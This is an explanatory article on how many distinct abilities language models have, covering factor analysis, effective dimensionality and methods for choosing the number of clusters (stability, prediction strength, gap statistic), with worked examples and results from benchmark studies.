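# How many distinct abilities does a language model have? What cluster validation and factor tests can show

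## What is being counted when we count a model's abilities?

Language models are programs trained to predict text. A single model can translate, write software, solve physics problems and answer questions about law. Researchers measure such skills with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They can observe a model's benchmark score, but they cannot directly observe an ability, meaning whatever in the model explains its success on a set of related tasks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, illustrates the difference by noting that users care little about a model's score on any particular mathematics benchmark, but care a lot about whether it can do mathematics before they let it file their taxes.

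Language models are tested on hundreds of overlapping benchmarks, which raises the question of how many distinct abilities the scores reflect. Psychologists have asked the same question about human intelligence tests for over a century, and they developed most of the statistical tools used to answer it. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply the main tool, factor analysis, to language models. But "number of abilities" can mean the number of groups into which similar tasks fall, the number of independent directions in which models differ, or the number of parts of a model that someone can change separately. These numbers can be very different for the same models and tests.

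### A small score matrix

The statistical methods start from a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per task or question. The invented example below shows the percentage of questions that five models answer correctly on three tasks. "Formatting" means following instructions about the layout of an answer.

| Model | Algebra | Physics | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 70 |
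| B | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 40 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 70 |

Every column has a mean of 50. The *variance* of a column is the average squared distance from its mean. For algebra the distances are −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, so the variance is 200. If all five models had scored 50, the variance would be zero and we couldn't use the column, because everything that follows depends on differences between models.

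*Correlation* measures whether two columns rise and fall together. To compute it for algebra and physics, we multiply each model's distance from the mean in algebra by its distance from the mean in physics, average the products to get 160, and divide by the square root of the product of the two variances, which is 200. The result is 0.8. A correlation of 1 means the two columns move in perfect proportion, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means one falls exactly as the other rises. Formatting has a correlation of 0 with both algebra and physics.

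Real score matrices contain both near-duplicates and loosely related tasks. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, analyzed 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models. BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, and MMLU-Pro, an exam in 14 subjects, correlate at 0.96. IFEval, which tests instruction-following, and MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories, correlate at only 0.32. Even within BBH, Kearns found correlations between tasks that ran from 0.93 down to 0.11 across 4,395 models. (Both analyses use rank correlation, which compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between them.)

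We now rescale the three invented columns so that each has a variance of 1, for a total of 3. The first *principal component* is the weighted sum of the columns that has the most variance, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Here it gives algebra and physics equal weight and formatting none. Its variance, called its *eigenvalue*, is 1.8. Each later component has the most variance possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The second is formatting alone, with an eigenvalue of 1.0, and the third is the difference between algebra and physics, with an eigenvalue of 0.2. The three components therefore account for 60, 33 and 7 percent of the total variance.

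Strictly, there are three dimensions, but the last is small. *Effective dimensionality* takes the sizes of the components into account by dividing the square of the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their squares. Here that is 9 / (1.8² + 1.0² + 0.2²), or about 2.1. The result would be 1 if one component accounted for all the variance, and 3 if all three accounted for equal amounts.

A *factor* is a different sort of object. A component is a summary of the scores, whereas a factor is an unobserved variable that we assume to have caused them. The usual model is

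x = Lf + e

where x is a model's list of scores, f its values on the factors, L the table of *loadings* (how strongly each task depends on each factor) and e whatever is peculiar to each task. Suppose one factor, call it quantitative skill, lies behind both algebra and physics with equal loadings. Loadings of 0.89 reproduce the correlation, since 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.8. Each task then has 0.8 of its variance in common with the other and 0.2 of its own. The factor accounts for 1.6 units of variance in all. The first component had 1.8, because it also swept up 0.2 units that belong to the separate tasks. Kearns makes the general point that component analysis amounts to a factor model with e set to zero, so that quirks such as the wording of a benchmark's instructions leak into the supposed abilities.

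A second consequence is that the number of factors can depend on which tests are included. Formatting has a component almost to itself but no factor, because factors explain correlations and formatting correlates with nothing else in the table. If a second formatting test were added, a factor would probably appear, even though the models hadn't changed.

### Groups, directions and parts

We can picture each model as a point whose position is given by its scores. A *cluster* is a group of points that lie closer to one another than to the rest, with a gap between groups. Three clusters are not the same as three dimensions, though the two are easy to confuse.

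If models are spread evenly along a straight line from weak to strong, they differ along one dimension and form no separate clusters, because there are no gaps between them. A clustering program set to find three groups will still return three, by cutting the line at arbitrary places. If the same models were bunched tightly at three points on the line, say small, medium and large ones, there would be three clusters but still one dimension. If they instead formed a round cloud that extended equally in five directions, there would be five dimensions but only one cluster.

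Something like the second picture occurs in practice, with tasks as the points. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard uses 20 categories of task to test whether models can call outside software tools. Sha and Zhao merged the most strongly correlated categories step by step until they had seven groups. Yet they computed an effective dimensionality of only about 1.5 for the same benchmark, with one component accounting for 81 percent of the variance. The two results are not fully comparable, because they clustered whole categories but computed the 1.5 from individual questions. The second component accounted for 26 percent of the variance across categories and 5 percent across questions.

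The dimensions we find also depend on which models we sample as much as on the tasks. Sha and Zhao found that scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR correlate at about +0.5 across all 4,576 models, but at −0.64 in a subset of 188 that over-represents well-known models. They attribute most of the reversal to the subset's different mix of model sizes. Counting dimensions in the subset alone would suggest a trade-off that is absent from the full set.

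Two tasks can correlate almost perfectly across models and still depend on different machinery, just as the lengths of people's left and right arms correlate although one arm can break without the other. So neither clusters nor dimensions show which parts of a model can change separately. Across models, the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, for example, are close to a single dimension (effective dimensionality 1.1), and mathematics and physics correlate at 0.99. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited three layers of the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2. They removed the directions in the weights that matter least to the model's error when averaged over a large body of text. The model's score on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro fell from 23.4 to 15.8 percent, while its computer science score hardly changed, from 26.1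 to 26.3 percent.

The edit damaged some abilities much more than others. On one word problem about sheep, the edited model repeated the original's reasoning word for word but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Across a wider set of tests, it kept 95 to 106 percent of the original's accuracy on logical reasoning, 66 to 74 percent on mathematics, and 3 to 16 percent on reciting memorized text word for word. I think this is strong evidence that some abilities are separable in this model, but it doesn't establish how many there are, because the tasks fall along a gradient with no obvious place to draw lines.

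A designer can even choose the number of parts. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) loosely define a capability as the ability to do one kind of task, and they build models from which some capabilities can be removed. They add small modules to each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on virology always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared part of the network. Switching the module off after training removes most of what the model learned from that text and leaves the rest of its knowledge nearly intact. In a simpler experiment on children's stories, they raised the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 and the separation held. They measure how well a model predicts text in a field, which is closer to knowledge of the field than to skill in using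 it, and they warn that heavily overlapping abilities may not be separable by any method.

A model's architecture can also affect how separable its abilities are. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) describes disabling up to 2 percent of a model's units, chosen because they were the most associated with one of two human language disorders, Broca's aphasia (halting speech) or Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech with poor comprehension). In an ordinary dense model, the two kinds of damage soon led to similarly low scores. Their effects stayed more distinct in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only some of its subnetworks.

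### Clustering models, tasks, questions and internal signals

Clustering needs a set of objects and a measure of distance between them. In a score matrix, the objects can be either the rows or the columns. Clustering the rows groups models that succeed and fail on the same things, and these groups mostly reflect the models' ancestry. *PhyloLM* (2024) infers a family tree from the text that models produce. Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Pythia, Qwen and Bloom models occupy distinct branches, while GPT-3, OPT and some Falcon models mix. *LLM DNA* (2025) extends the idea to 305 models and finds relationships that the models' developers had not documented.

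Many models are lightly retrained copies of others. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.90 between a base model and variants made from it with a retraining method that takes little compute. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an extreme case: when a Llama model and a vision model built on a close relative of it are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time. Models also tend to agree more on errors when they share a developer or base architecture, or are similar in size. However, for 15 small models making rough numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.

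A cluster of Llama models is therefore weak evidence about abilities. It can also distort the correlations, because fifty near-copies are counted as fifty independent observations. Clustering rows is useful for removing near-copies. Kearns reports that in a later factor study, Ilić and Gignac used clustering and some judgment to cut 3,862 models to 591 before they looked for abilities.

Clustering the columns gives more direct evidence about abilities, because it groups tasks that the same models do well on, whatever the tasks' topics. In the function-calling benchmark, simple tasks in Python, Java and JavaScript formed one group, with correlations of up to 0.84, which suggests that the choice of programming language makes little difference to which models succeed.

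*FailureScope* (2026) clusters single questions rather than whole tasks. It groups 1,253 hard questions, mainly by which of 18 models fail them, into 25 clusters, most of which include questions from more than one benchmark. The silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, is only 0.119 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that clusters overlap. Shuffling each model's results across the questions gives a lower score, so the failures have some real structure, but the clusters are not 25 well-separated abilities.

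Finally, researchers can cluster signals from inside a model instead of its scores. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), every cluster of examples contained a single task, and many contained only one variant of a task. On GPT-2, prompts that mention two people and prompts that mention three fell into separate clusters, although the task in both is to work out who received something. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) also describes clusters that match readable patterns in the training text. Most people would call these patterns or procedures rather than abilities, and a count of them will be much higher than a count of dimensions in a score matrix.

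### Why the number matters

The count can help in choosing tests. The six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard have an effective dimensionality of about 1.7. Sha and Zhao found that dropping MMLU-Pro changed it by less than 0.02, while dropping IFEval changed it by 0.30. An average over all six counts the overlap between BBH and MMLU-Pro twice, and the resulting ranking depends heavily on the weights. When Sha and Zhao weighted the benchmarks at random, a different model came first in 38 percent of trials.

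Averaging safety benchmarks can hide differences between models as well as count the same trait twice. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) finds three factors behind the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlate at 0.89, so the second adds little to the first. Both correlate negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Averaging all three would partly cancel out the differences in how strictly models refuse requests.

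The other use is in anticipating abilities that could enable severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. To offer a model that knows medicine but little virology, a developer needs separable parts, which can still exist when scores in the two subjects are highly correlated across models. For early warning, a developer needs to know about dimensions. If skill at cyberattacks rises along the same dimension as ordinary programming, developers can use ordinary programming tests to anticipate it to some extent, and several dangerous abilities might become usable at about the same time. If skill at cyberattacks has its own dimension, developers can't detect it from a score matrix without a column for cyberattacks.

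## How does stability-based clustering choose a number, and when is it right?

A clustering program returns as many groups as researchers ask for, so they need a separate way to choose the number, usually written K. One popular method is clustering stability, which is based on the idea that real groups should reappear when a researcher clusters a different random selection of tasks, unlike groups that depend on which tasks were selected.

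Stability-based clustering is attractive because nobody has to define a good cluster in advance, according to von Luxburg's review *Clustering stability* (2010). The clustering algorithm determines what the groups look like, and the researcher only checks whether it finds the same ones again. The method's weakness is that the most stable grouping isn't necessarily the right one, although groups that keep changing shouldn't be trusted.

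### From two subsamples to a number

The basic procedure has six steps:

1. Draw two random subsamples of the tasks.
2. Cluster each subsample into K groups with the same algorithm.
3. Match the labels of the two clusterings.
4. Measure how often the two clusterings disagree.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times and average the disagreement.
6. Do the same for every K up to some maximum, correct each average for the disagreement that chance would produce, and choose the K with the lowest result.

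The labels need matching because group numbers are arbitrary. Suppose that two subsamples share ten tasks, and that clustering them with K = 3 gives these groups:

| Task | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clustering | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Second clustering | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rows give every task a different label, but they describe nearly the same groups. Group 1 in the first row is plainly group 2 in the second, group 2 is group 3, and group 3 is group 1. After relabeling, only task g is in a different group, so the disagreement is 0.1. Ten groups can be relabeled in 3.6 million ways, but a standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best relabeling without trying them all.

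The correction for chance matters because disagreement tends to rise with K even in data without clusters. If both clusterings assigned labels at random, they would disagree on about 1 − 1/K of a large set of tasks even after the best relabeling, which is half the tasks when K = 2 and nine tenths when K = 10. A researcher can divide the measured disagreement by this figure, which turns the 0.1 above into 0.15. Alternatively, the researcher can generate reference data without clusters, run the whole procedure on them, and divide by the disagreement found there. Von Luxburg reports that the correction often made no difference in her experience, but that nobody had studied the matter thoroughly. For tasks spread along a line, as we will see, the choice of correction determines which K is chosen.

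Very small subsamples can destroy the structure the researcher is looking for, and very large ones are so alike that any grouping looks stable. Some researchers add random noise to the data instead of leaving points out. With a score matrix, researchers can also leave out some of the models, which shifts the positions of the tasks without removing any tasks. This check is weak if the matrix contains many near-copies of the same model, because leaving out a few of them at random hardly moves the tasks.

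### Three versions

In *A stability based method for discovering structure in clustered data*, Ben-Hur, Elisseeff and Guyon (2002) draw 100 pairs of overlapping subsamples for each K and compare the groupings on the points that both subsamples contain. They count the pairs of points that each clustering puts together, so they don't need to match cluster labels. In the example above, the first clustering puts 12 pairs of tasks together, the second puts 13 together, and 10 pairs are together in both. The similarity is 10 divided by the square root of 12 × 13, or 0.80, where 1 would mean identical groupings.

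They then look at all 100 similarities, not just their average. On an artificial data set with four clusters, the similarities were concentrated near 1 for K = 2, 3 and 4, and spread widely from K = 5 onward. Two groups were at least as stable as four because the four clusters lay in an upper pair and a lower pair. Ben-Hur and colleagues therefore choose the largest K that is still stable. On 208 points scattered evenly through a cube, no K stood out, and they correctly concluded that there were no clusters.

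In *Stability-Based Model Selection* (2002), Lange, Braun and colleagues split the data into two non-overlapping halves, since shared points can make the groupings look more alike than they are. They cluster both halves and use the groups in one half to train a classifier, a program that assigns labels to new points. The classifier labels the other half, and they compare its labels with the groups that clustering found in that half. After matching the labels, they divide the disagreement by the disagreement expected from random labels and choose the K with the lowest result. The journal version, *Stability-Based Validation of Clustering Solutions* (2004), interprets this quantity as the risk of misclassifying points when the clustering supplies the labels.

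Lange and colleagues tried this on the activity of 100 genes in 72 leukemia samples. The method chose three groups, which matched the three known types of the disease for 66 of the samples. They also tested it on points generated in three concentric rings. It found the rings when paired with a clustering algorithm that can follow curved shapes. The results were much less stable with k-means, which represents each group by its center and so works best on compact, round groups. The method therefore needs a clustering algorithm that can represent the groups in the data.

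*Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength* (Tibshirani and Walther, 2005) also splits the data in two, but scores a clustering by its worst group. Each group in the test half is scored by the share of its pairs of points that the centers from the training half also put together. The lowest of these scores is the *prediction strength*. Tibshirani and Walther choose the largest K whose prediction strength is above a threshold between 0.8 and 0.9.

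If the first row of the ten-task example is the test half's own clustering and the second row comes from the training centers, groups 1 and 3 score 1. Group 2 scores 0.33, because e and f stay together but g is separated from both. The prediction strength is the lowest of these scores, 0.33. Tibshirani and Walther use the lowest score rather than the average because, if data contain ten clusters and the algorithm looks for eleven, nine of the ten survive intact. The average over all the groups would still be about 0.9, and the extra group could go unnoticed.

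In their simulations, the method gave the right number in 49 or 50 of 50 runs on data with three or four well-separated clusters, and in all 50 runs on data spread evenly in ten dimensions, with no clusters. On four overlapping clusters, it was right only once and gave one cluster 35 times. They also applied it to gene activity in 85 breast cancer patients, for which an earlier study had described at least four classes. The prediction strength was 0.53 for two groups, 0.42 for three and 0.34 for four, so by this standard none of the divisions was reliable.

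### Why a stable grouping need not contain clusters

*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, a 2006 theoretical paper by Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, challenged the whole approach. They studied algorithms that minimize an objective function, which for k-means is the average squared distance from each point to the nearest of K centers. They analyzed how an ideal version, which always finds the centers that minimize the objective, behaves as the samples grow.

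Their uniqueness theorem states that if a single solution has the lowest cost for the population from which the samples come, the disagreement between the groupings of two samples shrinks to zero as the samples grow. This is because the cost of any set of centers, measured on a sample, approaches its true cost as the sample grows, so the best solutions for both samples approach the same one. If several solutions tie for the lowest true cost, random differences between the samples determine which is best for each, and the disagreement remains.

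Neither condition refers to clusters. The paper gives an example with points spread evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. There are clearly two clusters, so K = 3 is wrong. When each interval contains half of the points, K = 3 is also unstable, because centers at 2, 13 and 15 fit the points exactly as well as centers at 1, 3 and 14. But if the right-hand interval contains slightly more than half of the points, splitting it is the single best solution, so K = 3 becomes stable even though there are still two clusters. Ben-David and colleagues argue that real data are rarely perfectly symmetrical, so exact ties are rare and an ideal algorithm would be stable at almost any K. A follow-up, *Stability of K-Means Clustering* (2007), proved that for populations with finitely many possible values, stability depends only on the number of best solutions.

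For language models, the most important case is a line filled evenly with tasks. Suppose that tasks range from pure recall of facts at 0 to pure reasoning at 1, with every mixture equally common. This line contains no clusters, yet k-means has a single best solution for every K. It cuts the line at 1/2 for two groups, at 1/3 and 2/3 for three, and at the quarter points for four. By the theorem, all of these groupings are stable.

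With a finite number of tasks, the cuts shift a little from sample to sample, because each center is an average over a limited number of tasks. For large samples, the expected disagreement between two independent samples of n tasks works out at about 0.33/√n for two groups, 0.94/√n for three and 1.81/√n for four. As percentages of the tasks, this gives:

| Tasks in each sample | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
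|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 | 9.4 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Dividing by the random-label figure does not change how the values of K rank, so a researcher who picks the most stable K will always choose 2. With 1,000 tasks in each sample, the two samples would place 99 percent of tasks in the same half of the line. The researcher could easily conclude that the models have one ability for recall and another for reasoning.

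Prediction strength fails differently, by finding more groups simply because the researcher has collected more tasks. At K = 2 with 100 tasks in each half, its expected value is about 0.88, which passes the threshold of 0.8. As the number of tasks grows, the prediction strength at every K approaches 1, so the largest K above the threshold keeps rising.

Tibshirani and Walther proved that their method finds the right number for well-separated, ball-shaped clusters, but only in two or more dimensions. The proof relies on a ball having no preferred direction for a cut. Clustering two samples will usually split the ball at different angles, so the halves won't match. A line can only be cut across, so clustering two samples splits it in nearly the same place. For the same reason, good results on evenly filled cubes, such as the one in Ben-Hur's experiment, are weak evidence that stability-based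 clustering will work on data that lie mostly along one dimension.

Data on language models can come close to this case. One example is the gradient from reciting text to logical reasoning in the tests by Merullo and colleagues. The problem also arises when researchers cluster models that range evenly from weak to strong.

### What stability still detects

Stability can still be useful despite the theorem, which describes what happens with unlimited data. In practice, disagreement can be shrinking toward zero for two values of K but faster for one of them. *Stability and Model Selection in K-Means Clustering* (2010) responds to the criticism by working out how disagreement behaves in large samples when it is multiplied by √n. In the example of the line, this leaves the constants 0.33, 0.94 and 1.81. The constants depend on how many points lie near the boundaries between groups. A small shift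 in a boundary moves many points into another group if the boundary runs through a crowded region, but none if it runs through an empty gap.

This gives stability some connection to real clusters, since too large a K forces the algorithm to cut through a crowded region, but the connection is imperfect. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) constructed cases in which a boundary through a crowded region is stable. They also showed that, without strong assumptions about the data, the stability measured in a finite sample is not guaranteed to be close to its true value. The counterexamples seem artificial to von Luxburg and unlikely to arise in practice. The evenly filled line is a more ordinary problem. It is equally crowded everywhere, so no boundary can fall in a gap, and K = 2 is the most stable choice largely because it requires only one boundary.

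The algorithm itself can also cause instability. Ordinary k-means begins with K centers in random positions, assigns each point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. It can get stuck in an arrangement that is not the best one, so two runs may disagree even on identical data. Von Luxburg suspects that this causes more of the instability seen in practice than small shifts of the boundaries do.

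Such failures can help show when K is too large. Take two well-separated Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters on a line. With K = 2 and one starting center in each cluster, the centers stay in their clusters and every run gives the same result. With K = 3, one cluster must receive two centers, and the centers don't cross the gap. K-means splits the left cluster in about half of the runs and the right cluster in the rest. This disagreement correctly indicates that three clusters are too many. The proof covers only this simple setting, though von Luxburg expects the pattern to hold more widely.

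When K is too small, whether the clustering is stable depends on the data. In one of von Luxburg's examples, k-means with K = 2 nearly always merged the same two of three equal clusters, so the wrong K looked stable. When one cluster held 60 percent of the points and the others 20 percent each, different runs merged different pairs. Stability is therefore better at detecting too many groups than too few, which supports Ben-Hur's rule of taking the largest stable K.

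Careful use of k-means can weaken the test. Researchers often run k-means from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest squared error. This brings it closer to the theorem's ideal algorithm and removes some of the disagreement that would have exposed a wrong K. On the evenly filled line, different starting points would rarely expose a wrong K even if researchers kept every result. When k-means stops there, each center lies in the middle of its interval and each cut lies midway between two centers. Neighboring intervals must then be equally long, so with plenty of tasks nearly every run ends at the same equal division.

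These results also apply only to fairly small numbers of clusters, on the order of 10 rather than 100. With many clusters, one misplaced boundary has little effect on the total disagreement, and random starting centers are more likely to miss some clusters. Von Luxburg also calls the question of whether a data set has 100 or 105 clusters "pretty useless".

### Two repairs

Stability-based methods can choose too many clusters even when clusters exist. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (Mourer, Forest and colleagues, 2020) describes data made of two Gaussians for which resampling methods choose 4 or 6 clusters. Both numbers are even, probably because three groups require an arbitrary choice of which Gaussian to split, whereas four or six can divide both in the same way. Tibshirani and Walther's simulations contain a similar pattern. On two long, thin clusters,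 prediction strength with k-means gave the correct number, 2, in 27 of 50 runs, but it gave 4 in 19 runs and 3 in only two. When the long clusters lay close together, it gave 4 in 31 runs.

Mourer and colleagues disturb the data by adding noise instead of drawing subsamples. They also require that a stable grouping contain no group that itself splits into stable parts. Their score is the stability of the whole grouping minus the stability of further splits within its groups. If K = 4 has cut each Gaussian in half, the halves may be stable, but the two-group solution should score higher because neither Gaussian has a natural dividing line. They compared the score with other methods, including those of Lange and Ben-Hur, on 80 data sets and report that it selects K effectively.

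The second requirement should also help with the evenly filled line. Each half of such a line is a shorter line of the same kind and can be split about as stably as the whole, so high stability at K = 2 would be weak evidence for two clusters.

The other fix is to compare the result with data known to contain a single group. This comparison is most clearly needed in *consensus clustering*, which biologists often use to look for subtypes of disease. They cluster many subsamples and record how often each pair of patients falls into the same group. If the clusters are clear, most pairs are together almost always or almost never. The share of pairs in between, called the proportion of ambiguous clustering, should be lowest at the right K.

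*M3C* (John, Watson and colleagues, 2020) simulated data with only one cluster and ran consensus clustering for K from 2 to 10. The proportion of ambiguous pairs fell steadily as K rose, so the method chose ten clusters, the most allowed. To correct for this, the paper simulates many one-cluster data sets with the same correlations between columns as the real data, then tests for each K whether the real data give fewer ambiguous pairs than the simulations do.

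John and colleagues applied the test to seven published studies. Two of these, one on lupus and one on breast cancer, had reported seven groups using other clustering methods, but John and colleagues found no significant evidence for more than one group in either. The corrected count was not always lower than the published one. A study of brain tumors kept its four groups, although the uncorrected measure would have chosen ten, and three other studies went from four groups to five, six and eight.

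When tasks lie along a line, the result depends on the simulated data. If the simulated tasks fill the same line evenly, their clusters are as stable as the real ones at every K, and the test finds no groups. A common shortcut is to shuffle each column of the data separately, but this destroys the correlations and turns the line into a rounder cloud with no single obvious place to divide it. The real tasks will then look far more stable than the simulated ones, and the test will find groups that don't exist.

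The simulations in *M3C* avoid this mistake by keeping the correlations, but they assume that a single group is bell-shaped. A bell-shaped spread is most crowded in the middle, where k-means cuts it in two, so the split is less stable than it would be for an even spread. With 100 tasks in each sample, the expected disagreement at K = 2 is about 7.5 percent for a bell-shaped spread along a line and 3.3 percent for an even one. Evenly spread tasks could therefore appear significantly more stable than a single group, even though no gap divides them.

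## How does the gap statistic choose a number, and what does it compare with?

The gap statistic measures how tightly tasks are packed within their groups and compares this with the same measure on artificial data that contain no clusters. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001) presented it in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set* for use with any clustering algorithm, and it usually outperformed the alternatives in their simulations. The number of clusters it chooses depends on the artificial data used, and one common choice makes tasks that lie along a line look like many clusters.

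### From spread to a number

The within-cluster spread, W(K), is the sum of the squared distances from each task to the mean of its group when the tasks are divided into K groups. W(K) falls as K rises whether or not the data has clusters, and it reaches zero when every task has its own group. Researchers often plot W(K) against K and look for an elbow, a point after which adding groups reduces W(K) much less. But the curve also flattens in data without clusters, so it is easy to see an elbow where there are no clusters.

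The gap statistic replaces this visual judgment with a comparison:

Gap(K) = E*[log W(K)] − log W(K)

The second term comes from the real tasks. The first is the average of log W(K) over many *reference data sets*, each with as many points as there are tasks, scattered evenly through a box that covers the range of the real data. (All logarithms here are natural.) Tibshirani and colleagues choose the smallest K for which

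Gap(K) ≥ Gap(K+1) − s(K+1)

where s(K+1) is the standard deviation of log W(K+1) across the reference data sets, multiplied by √(1 + 1/B) because there are only B of them. In other words, they add groups until one more group no longer raises the gap by more than this margin.

The gap statistic can choose one cluster because W(1) can be calculated as the spread of all the tasks around their overall mean. The silhouette score needs at least two clusters to compare, so it can't choose one. Pérez-Reche (2026) notes in *The elbow statistic* that many procedures tend to report more than one cluster even when the data have no structure.

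The rule depends only on changes in the gap, so a negative gap need not be a problem. Merigo, Anfossi and Chicco (2026), in *The Gap Statistic can be misleading*, showed that the gap at K = 2 can be negative for two well-separated groups, and they advise against trusting negative values. In their main example, the points lie on the outlines of two squares set one square's width apart. With squared distances and many points, the gap works out at about −0.47 for one group, −0.21 for two and −0.46 for three, so the rule still correctly chooses two.

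The number of clusters chosen can also depend on the software. R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters* describes a function that by default adds up plain distances instead of squared ones and uses a slightly different stopping rule. For one example curve in the documentation, the 2001 rule gives three clusters, another published rule gives five, and taking the highest gap gives six.

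### A worked example on a line

Suppose there are many tasks and they all lie on a line, so the reference box is an interval. Cutting an evenly filled interval at its midpoint makes the distances within clusters half as large, so W falls to a quarter of its value and log W falls by 1.39.

Splitting tasks that follow a bell curve into two clusters reduces W less than splitting the uniform reference does, because most of the tasks are already close to the mean. W falls only to 36 percent of its original value, a change of −1.01 in log W. The gap therefore falls by 0.37 between K = 1 and K = 2, and the estimated number of clusters is one.

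If the data instead form two tight groups of equal size, with means 0 and 1 and a variance of 0.01 each, the average squared distance from the overall mean is 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26. Separating the groups reduces it to 0.01. Log W falls by 3.26, so the gap rises by 1.87. Adding a third group would mean splitting one of the tight groups, which lowers log W less than adding a third group does in the evenly filled interval. The gap therefore falls, and the estimate is two groups.

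| Tasks | Log W, K = 1 to 2 | Gap, K = 1 to 2 | Log W, K = 2 to 3 | Gap, K = 2 to 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | −1.39 | 0 | −0.81 | 0 | usually 1 |
| One bell curve | −1.01 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.16 | 1 |
| Two tight groups | −3.26 | +1.87 | −0.38 | −0.43 | 2 |

Tasks spread evenly along a line are the borderline case because they match the reference exactly, so their gap changes only by chance. The margin s(2) is about 0.8 standard deviations of that chance variation, so in large samples the rule chooses more than one group about one time in five. That error rate is high, but choosing the most stable K would give two groups every time.

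Because the gap statistic compares the data with an even spread, it can also miss groups that overlap. A mixture of two equal one-dimensional bell curves has two peaks once their means are more than 2 standard deviations apart, but the gap statistic favors two groups only when the means are more than about 3 standard deviations apart.

### A line of tasks in a space of 60 models

In a score matrix, each task is a point with one coordinate per model. Suppose there are 60 models and the tasks differ only in difficulty, so that a harder task lowers all 60 scores by the same amount. The tasks then lie on a straight line in 60-dimensional space.

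The simplest reference box has one side for each model, equal to the range of that model's scores. The real tasks lie along one diagonal of this box, while the reference points fill it in all 60 directions. Splitting the box into two groups halves only one of its 60 sides and removes 1.25 percent of the spread, and halving every side would take 2⁶⁰ groups.

Pérez-Reche gives the general result for a box with p dimensions: when K is large, the part of the spread that depends on K shrinks in proportion to K^(−2/p), so log W(K) falls by only about (2/p) log K. For 60 models (p = 60) and four groups, that is 0.05. On the line, log W(K) falls by 2 log K regardless of the number of models, which is 2.77 for four groups. The gap therefore exceeds its value at K = 1 by about 1.4 at K = 2, 2.2 at K = 3 and 2.7 at K = 4, and it keeps rising, so the rule gives many clusters even though the line has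 none.

A researcher who clusters models instead of tasks faces the same problem with far fewer dimensions. If models range evenly from weak to strong on six benchmarks, splitting them into two clusters lowers log W by 1.39. Splitting points spread uniformly through a six-dimensional box with equal sides lowers it by only 0.13.

Aligning the box with the principal components of the data fixes this. The researcher finds the range of the tasks along each component, scatters reference points evenly over those ranges, and rotates the points back into the original coordinates. If the tasks lie on a straight line, they vary along only one component, so the reference points also fill a line evenly and the gap stays flat, as in the first row of the table. The function in R uses an aligned box by default, but Merigo and colleagues describe the unaligned box as the usual choice. A reported gap statistic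 is hard to interpret without knowing which box the researchers used.

Alignment works less well if the line bends, as it often does when the scores are percentages. On moderately hard tasks, weak models may already be failing while strong models still score close to 100. On the hardest tasks, the strong models' scores fall, but the weak models' scores can't go much lower. Suppose the tasks are spread evenly along a half circle. The aligned box is then a rectangle twice as long as it is wide. Splitting the points into two clusters lowers log W by 1.14 for the tasks and by 0.92 for the rectangle, so with enough tasks the rule reports more than one cluster, even though the curve has no breaks.

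The logarithm can cause a separate problem in high dimensions. Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid (2011), in *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function*, simulated 50 points scattered through a 100-dimensional box and another 50 along one of its edges. The original gap statistic reported ten or more clusters in 995 of 1,000 runs. With so many dimensions, W falls by nearly equal steps in the real and the reference data, so the difference between the two values barely changes. But the original statistic subtracts their logarithms, so it depends on their ratio, which grows as both values shrink. Without the logarithm, the statistic gave the correct answer, two, in all 1,000 runs.

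Leaving out the logarithm would not help with the line of tasks. Splitting the data into two groups removes three quarters of W for the real tasks and about 1 percent for the unaligned box, so two groups look much better than one with or without the logarithm.

### Few tasks and unequal groups

Many score matrices have only tens of tasks, such as the function-calling benchmark, which has 20 categories. For n tasks spread evenly on a line, the margin s is about 0.9/√n, which is 0.03 for 1,000 tasks but 0.2 for 20. With 20 tasks, a rise in the gap of less than 0.2 therefore does not count under the rule.

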